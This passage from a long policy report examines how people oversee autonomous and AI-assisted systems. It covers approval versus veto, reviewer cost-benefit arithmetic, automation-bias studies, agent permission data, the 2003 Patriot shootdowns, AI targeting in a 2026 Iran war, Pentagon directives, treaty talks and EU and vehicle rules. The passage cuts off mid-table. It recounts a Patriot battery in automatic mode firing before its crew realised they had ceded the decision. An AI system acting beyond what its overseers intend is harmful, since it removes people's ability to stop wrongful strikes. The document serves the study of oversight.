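4. For the remaining decisions, is it worse to act wrongly or to fail to act when nobody answers? If acting wrongly is worse, the system should need approval. If failing to act is worse, it should give the supervisor a veto.

One machine can need all four arrangements. For the search drone, the answers might be:

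| Decision | Time for a person to answer | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve to avoid a tree | None | No | Prior authorisation, with limits on speed and height |
| Search one footpath before another | Minutes | Yes, the drone can go back | Later review of the route |
| Fly home early because the wind has risen | 30 seconds | Partly, at the cost of time and battery | Veto |
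| Leave the marked area to follow a possible sighting | Several minutes | No, if it flies over people who should have been warned | Approval |

Designers can often give people more time to decide by splitting a decision into parts. For example, people may have weeks to study whether a building is a legitimate military target, even if the chance to strike it lasts only seconds. A commander can make that judgment in advance and let a machine time the strike, provided someone checks that the building's use has not changed since.

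### When approval pays

Approval has costs as well as benefits. A reviewer stops some wrong actions, but also blocks some right ones and delays the rest. Approval is worth having when:

p × d × L > q × V + C

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| p | Chance that the machine's proposed action is wrong | 3% |
| d | Chance that the reviewer notices a wrong action and stops it | 50% or 30% |
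| L | Loss avoided by stopping it | $1,000,000 |
| q | Chance that an action is right and the reviewer blocks it | 4.85% |
| V | Value of a right action | $50,000 |
| C | Cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time | $10,000 |

In this invented example, 97 per cent of the machine's proposals are right and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5 per cent of those, which gives the 4.85 per cent. Wrongly blocked actions therefore cost $2,425 per decision on average, and with the delay the total is $12,425. The benefit depends on the reviewer:

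Catches half the errors: 0.03 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $15,000
Catches 30 per cent: 0.03 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $9,000

A reviewer is worth having only if they catch more than about 41 per cent of errors ($12,425 / $30,000), which the better reviewer does and the weaker one does not. An organisation that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch cannot tell whether they exceed this rate.

The case for approval weakens as the machine improves. If its error rate fell to 1 per cent, even a perfect reviewer would save only $10,000 per decision. The case is stronger when an error would cost more. At a loss of $10 million, the weaker reviewer would save $90,000. Approval is less valuable when losses can be reversed. If a later review could recover 90 per cent of a $1 million loss, approval would avoid only the other $100,000, and the better reviewer would save $1,500.

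Reviewing only the cases where the system is uncertain can change whether review is worth its cost. Suppose the system can flag the tenth of its proposals that contains 80 per cent of its errors. In that group, 24 per cent of proposals are wrong, and each check by the weaker reviewer saves $72,000 and costs about $11,900. Fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining proposals are wrong, and neither reviewer is worth the cost of checking them. This approach works only if the system's uncertainty is a good predictor of its errors, because errors made with high confidence can go unreviewed.

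### The reviewers' capacity

The detection rate also depends on how many decisions each reviewer faces. At one minute per option, checking the Air Force tools' 6,000 options within an hour would take 100 officers. Five officers would have only three seconds per option. They might still approve every option, but a detection rate measured on one-minute reviews would not apply to three-second reviews.

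In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants trained in psychology or computer science a similar problem. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to improve interface design, so they do not show which approach catches more errors, but selective checking at least fits the time available.

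A system needs a rule for what to do when requests arrive faster than people can review them, because otherwise reviewers will spend less time on each one. The system can slow down, send only the most serious requests, or move to a safe state.

### How well people supervise machines

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways people can do this, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the person and system together outperform either alone. The evidence for all three is discouraging, though less so in some conditions.

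A person who has to take over must first notice that something is wrong. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two hours. The task was duller than most control-room work, but a reliable autonomous system gives its supervisor far fewer events to notice. Unlike such a supervisor, the drivers in the takeover studies had an alert from the car when they needed to act, yet they still took nearly three seconds on average.

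Detecting errors is harder when the machine offers an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led people to reject it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with accurate gauges. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time.

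Experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. If a correct reading despite a wrong suggestion counts as catching the error, only the very experienced group would pass the 41 per cent break-even point in the example above.

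General instruction about AI may not stop people from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases had a diagnostic score of about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the group whose advice had not been altered. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

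*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments, is the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The combinations lost most in tasks that required a decision and tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something. They outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

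That last pattern is a reason not to add a human approver to a superhuman machine by default. People seem to struggle to tell when to overrule a better decision-maker, so they override some right answers and accept some wrong ones. But the result is an average over experiments, and it is weak evidence about a reviewer who knows something the machine doesn't. For example, a duty manager who knows that surgery is under way can improve on the decisions of a program that detects attacks better than she does.

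### How people supervise software agents

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks permission by default before it runs many commands or changes a file. The company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. They may be approving without looking, or the requests they approve may be harmless. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve harmful requests.

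Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. They appear to move from approving actions to supervising with a veto. This may be a good use of their attention, since most programming mistakes are reversible, but the figures do not measure whether they interrupted in time or at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so much of the supervision depended on the agent recognising when it was uncertain.

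Companies can also have another AI do some of the checking. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI developers increasingly do this internally, even for safety evaluations, and that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The person supervising then has to judge the checking AI as well as the agent.

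### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. People were supervising the batteries in both cases.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification query and received no reply, because the Tornado's identification equipment was not working. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

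The crew had the authority to hold fire but little basis for doing so. The criteria for classifying an object as a missile were broad enough to include the Tornado's flight path. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment to connect it to the wider air-defence network, so the crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

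On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The crew received an order to ready their launchers for a possible engagement. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved thought they could still decide whether to fire, but by selecting automatic mode they had already left that decision to the system.

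In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine attacking ballistic missiles. Suppose that every sortie passed a Patriot battery and that the system mistook one in 10,000 for a missile. About four of its 13 missile alerts, nearly a third, would have been false. A crew that knew this would have had more reason to hesitate. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

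The Patriot cases show that a minute is too short for a reviewer who has no independent information and has never practised recognising the system's mistakes. They do not show that approval is always better, because a real missile would have killed the crew while they waited.

### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used AI much more widely in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main program was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture. It then finds the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes courses of action, with routes and munitions. A commander can select a strike package by clicking on a screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the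 user orders the strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US operation, made the same distinction. On 11 March he said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, but that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). He did not name the AI systems in the March statement. The reported remarks also don't include how long reviewers spent on each target, what evidence they saw or what share of recommendations they rejected. Those facts are needed to judge whether the approval was effective.

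American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and more than 13,000 in 38 days by the White House's count, which Klare cites. If each of the first 1,000 had needed half an hour of one person's time that day, 21 people working continuously could have reviewed them. A large military headquarters could have supplied that many people, and analysts may have prepared many of the targets long before. The totals alone therefore do not prove that review was superficial.

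One strike on the first day hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts are higher. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Defense One (2026) reports that a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the compound, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

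Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said human analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. The site was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and people would have reviewed the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

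Later reporting by Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to the account in The Straits Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets.

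Both accounts can be right. People left an error in the record, and other people may have trusted software to find it, though the software's maker says that was not its responsibility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that an analyst reportedly recorded some of the changes as early as 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer who saw only the main database could have studied the entry for an hour without learning that the building was a school. In the approval formula, the detection rate for that error was close to zero, and adding reviewers with the same database would not have raised it.

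The central facts have not been published. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until at least after the November midterm elections. According to Arab News, the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding. The same article cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site, but none of these reports shows that a machine chose and attacked the school by itself.

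### Is approval at machine speed worth keeping?

Some people conclude from such cases that approval is often just a formality. According to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, human review may be a handicap against a faster opponent, and reviewers add little or nothing unless they redo the machine's work, which gives up most of its speed. The article limits this argument to situations where speed decides the outcome, and it accepts that reviewers sometimes catch obvious errors and provide corrections that improve the model.

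Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. A reviewer can ask when someone last photographed a building without rebuilding the strike plan. Albergotti reports that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school. Reviewers could make a few such checks where the machine or its data is weak and still keep most of the system's speed.

Others hold that people must keep the decision to use force even when a machine would be faster. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, Hehir (2026) calls for clear human responsibility for every targeting decision. She argues that machines cannot recognise the value of hesitation, and that an army could inflict enormous civilian losses through many strikes that each seem lawful on their own. Approving strikes one at a time would not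 prevent this, so her argument implies that someone must also judge the total civilian losses.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI does not change who is responsible for mistakes but makes people feel less responsible, which may make them more willing to use force. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on what the machine tells them. Her concern resembles the Cipher Brief's, but it can support giving reviewers more time instead of removing them.

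Human judgement can catch a system's error, but it is not a reliable safeguard if it depends on having an unusual person on duty. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and refused to report a confirmed attack. He had knowledge that the system did not use, and he was willing to act on it. But he also told the BBC, as Arab News recounts, that the authorities were "lucky it was me on shift".

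The disagreement is partly about facts that measurements could settle, such as how many errors reviewers catch and how much harm a delay causes. It is also about whether a human decision has value apart from the errors it prevents. Someone who believes that a person should never die by a machine's decision will not accept a calculation that counts approval as a loss, and the formula above does not disprove this view. However, a reviewer who spends two seconds on each case does not satisfy that view either, because the reviewer has not really decided.

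Sorting decisions by how much time they allow removes some of the conflict. A missile defence system cannot wait for human review, but it can be limited to a narrow list of targets that excludes people. A fixed building will usually still be there after an hour's check, so human review is only a small handicap. The hardest cases are people and vehicles that may disappear within minutes, where delay is a real military disadvantage and a mistake kills people. Governments should admit that they will sometimes lose the target if people make these decisions, and that delegating them to a machine means accepting its errors in advance.

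### Making oversight real

Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues summarise, argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired reviewer doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does an alert one whose "stop" button only files a complaint. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. In that situation, an official duty to provide human oversight does little to make the system safer.

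The organisation should measure how long slow but competent reviewers need and set the rate of requests to match. It also needs enough staff. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office does not approve individual strikes, but Gaube and colleagues argue that real-time review should have other layers of oversight above it, in which people look for patterns across many decisions and enforce the rules.

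Reviewers need information that does not come from the system they are checking. For a target, that might be a recent image and the date of the last independent check. A confidence score is a poor substitute, because a machine working from a false record can still report high confidence. Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the recommendation may also reduce automation bias, though it takes somewhat longer.

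A supervisor's authority should include permission to be wrong. If an officer has to justify every refusal but never an approval, the easiest choice is to approve. Supervisors should be able to refuse or pause an action without a superior's consent, and the organisation should judge them on what they could have known at the time. They also need to know which mode the system is in, because a crew that believes a weapon is in manual mode cannot veto what it does automatically.

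Training should include the errors the system is known to make. A trainer can plant some of them among ordinary cases, as airport security staff do with images of weapons, and count how many the reviewers catch. The detection rate is also the missing number in the approval formula. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent, so it could still be below the 41 per cent break-even point. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43 to 57 per cent, and approval is probably worthwhile. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the trainer must remove them before anyone can act on them.

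Finally, the system should require few decisions from people and make each one clear. Maven or a similar program could group proposals with the same weakness instead of sending 1,000 of them with an "approve" button. It could then present a question that a person can answer, such as whether anyone has confirmed what 12 buildings are used for since they were last photographed. An alert should show what has changed, the deadline for responding and what the system will do if nobody responds. If most alerts need no action, the designers should correct the threshold before reviewers learn to ignore the alerts.

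## What law and official policy require

A builder who has chosen which decisions to leave to people still has to check whether that choice is legal. The laws of war and each country's policy apply to weapons. In Europe, the EU AI Act and vehicle approval rules cover many civil systems. Of the rules described here, only the vehicle rules specify how many seconds a person must have to respond.

### The laws of war

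No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties: the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. People bear these duties, because a machine has no legal obligations. A commander who activates a weapon that selects its own targets must therefore judge beforehand whether the attacks it might make would be lawful.

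The law sets no minimum time for that judgement. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, so a crew with a minute to stop a missile can check less than staff planning a strike on a fixed building. Having little time can justify a quicker check, but it does not make an indiscriminate attack lawful.

The commander's judgement also has to stay valid for as long as the weapon is active. Anews explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Suppose civilian lorries that the weapon could mistake for missile launchers enter its search area at random, twice an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 63 per cent (1 − e⁻¹) during a 30-minute search and about 10 per cent during a 3-minute search. Tight limits on time and area can therefore prevent some mistakes a person might have caught at the last second. The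 International Committee of the Red Cross warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The central requirement of the revised policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

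The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to activate a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. CNAS (2023), a think tank, described the phrase as a centrepiece of the US position in international talks. Some flexibility makes sense, because one fixed level of judgement would hardly suit both a missile defence and a strike on a building. But an assessor cannot tell from the text whether 10 seconds of review is enough.

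Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but not a model of tank. The weapon may find and track potential targets, suggest them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot.

This definition sets no minimum time for the operator's choice. If software proposes 100 vehicles as targets and an officer accepts each one after two seconds, the weapons that strike them can still count as semi-autonomous, which exempts them from the directive's senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The assessment would then cover the software that proposes targets as well as the missile.

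### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

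At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. They have to confirm, among other things, that the weapon will complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Getting that input will rarely be practical for a weapon that has only two seconds to act, so the builder has to make sure it can stop safely.

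By the second review, the builder needs results from realistic tests that include an opponent's likely countermeasures. The officials also check that:

- trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off
- someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures
- programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly
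- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The requirement about controls addresses the kind of confusion over automatic mode that led to the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", which makes the rule hard to apply to a neural network. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in many situations even when the developers meant to correct only one. The developers therefore need test results that compare the old and new versions.

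The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not require the lowest possible risk, and it gives no number for what is acceptable.

### Exemptions for fast defences

Some of the weapons with the least time to act are exempt from the senior review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed vehicles. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption applies to defense against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. These supervised systems may select only equipment as targets, and an operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

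An exempt weapon must still undergo testing and legal review and comply with the rule on human judgement. A missile defence system like the Patriot would probably qualify for an exemption, but the restriction to equipment targets does not help when such a system mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Assessors should therefore examine how well an exempt system identifies targets at least as closely as the senior officials would have.

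The directive does not cover cyber weapons, cyber defences, unarmed vehicles or mines. It also does not apply to the CIA or the police, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. A legislative provision that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces calls for written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver, including the reasons and expected duration. Outsiders have little chance to learn how officials apply the rules. The Pentagon told a reporter that it could not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

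A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how closely military AI projects follow the department's broader guidelines. It covered officials from 10 of more than 300 projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage. But an autonomous weapon that goes through the senior review needs a monitoring plan before fielding, so a builder who still does not know whether anyone will monitor the weapon should not pass.

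### The rewrite of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text. A weapon can take years to develop, so with yearly reviews the rules may change several times between its two approvals.

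Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks. He asked how the new text would protect American troops from friendly fire, and warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict US access to bases or airspace.

US military guidance on choosing targets has already moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision from April 2026. The revised guidance describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person initiates them. The person would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The document gives the speed of future warfare as one reason US forces may need completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear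 ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true of current practice even if the guidance prepares for something different.

The Pentagon is also shortening its own procedures. In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, it asks lawyers to finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the rules on operational use.

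### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A government may also disagree with its suppliers about the limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive actions, which the association calls unprecedented, against the company.

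Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

The government set out its general reasoning in the June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic. The government wants forces to have full confidence that their AI tools will be available when they matter most, and to protect the constitutional chain of command. Agencies must therefore ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, in *National Security Memorandum Aims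 to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

A supplier that could switch off a missile defence during an attack would be dangerous, and voters cannot remove a company's managers. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit when official policy does not define the appropriate level of judgement, and a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails. The directive's review before fielding could settle the factual part of the dispute, because a weapon that is too unreliable should fail it, but only if officials do the review thoroughly and do not waive it.

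The two sides also lacked a shared official definition of the weapons in dispute. The 2023 directive defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not "fully autonomous" ones. A supervised missile defence is autonomous under the directive, yet a contract that excludes fully autonomous weapons might permit it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A contract could avoid the problem by listing the actions the model may take, as an action envelope does.

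### Negotiations on a weapons treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on what an agreement might contain. Their report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out earlier references to ethics, design, development,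 predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of the omitted terms would have been the easiest to turn into technical requirements, because engineers can measure how reliable a weapon is and record how it reached a decision.

Most states want binding rules. On 29 October, 163 of them voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists five opponents: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained, including China and Iran. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that an earlier, weaker resolution, which provided only for consultations, had similar support in the full Assembly in December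 2024, passing by 166 votes to 3.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. The states compromised on two years of work to draft an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the states would decide at the end whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture.

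Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Builders are therefore unlikely to face a binding rule from this process before late 2028.

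The Red Cross wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, though better testing might exempt some of them. The other would cover weapons that target people directly, even if they recognised combatants more accurately than soldiers do. A defence system that fires only at missiles could remain legal.

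States that oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would rely mainly on existing law and their own national rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the argument that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. China says it would support a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", a position that the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes as calculated ambiguity. States can revise national rules more quickly than a treaty as the technology changes, but they can also loosen them more quickly, and the rules do not bind an opponent.

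### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or act as safety components in the electricity supply. It requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
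- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These are mostly the powers of a person on the loop. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match, except in some police, border and asylum work.

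Article 14 gives no response times. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which could permit machines that act faster than people. For example, no overseer could stop a protective relay on the power grid in time, so the builder would have to argue that people control the system by choosing its settings, switching it off and reviewing its actions afterwards. The article does not settle whether this is enough.

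Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not specify what share of the system's errors overseers must catch. An on-screen warning might help to meet the wording, but an assessor could ask for measurements of how often overseers catch errors as better evidence.

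A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A builder starting a long project should still plan for them, because adding a safe way to stop can require changes to the whole design.

The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same route-planning software to an army and a rescue service, the exclusion covers only the army's use.

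### Approval of automated driving

Vehicle rules allow a machine to brake or steer without human approval. UN Regulation 157, whose following-distance model appeared earlier, covers automated lane keeping on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. An authority must approve the vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it with this function.

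In exchange, the manufacturer must ensure that the car does not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, checks that the driver is available, and brakes or swerves by itself in an emergency. The car must also record when the system was active, when it asked the driver to take over and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety processes as well as the car.

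If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, and may then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), this requires:

Distance = 36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 m

For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, the car must therefore prompt the driver to take over while it is still more than half a kilometre away. A map usually makes this possible. If a lorry drops its load, the driver has no time to take over, so the regulation requires the car to respond without the driver.

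### Who must be present, and who answers for harm

| Rule | Must a person approve each action? | What people can decide beforehand | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
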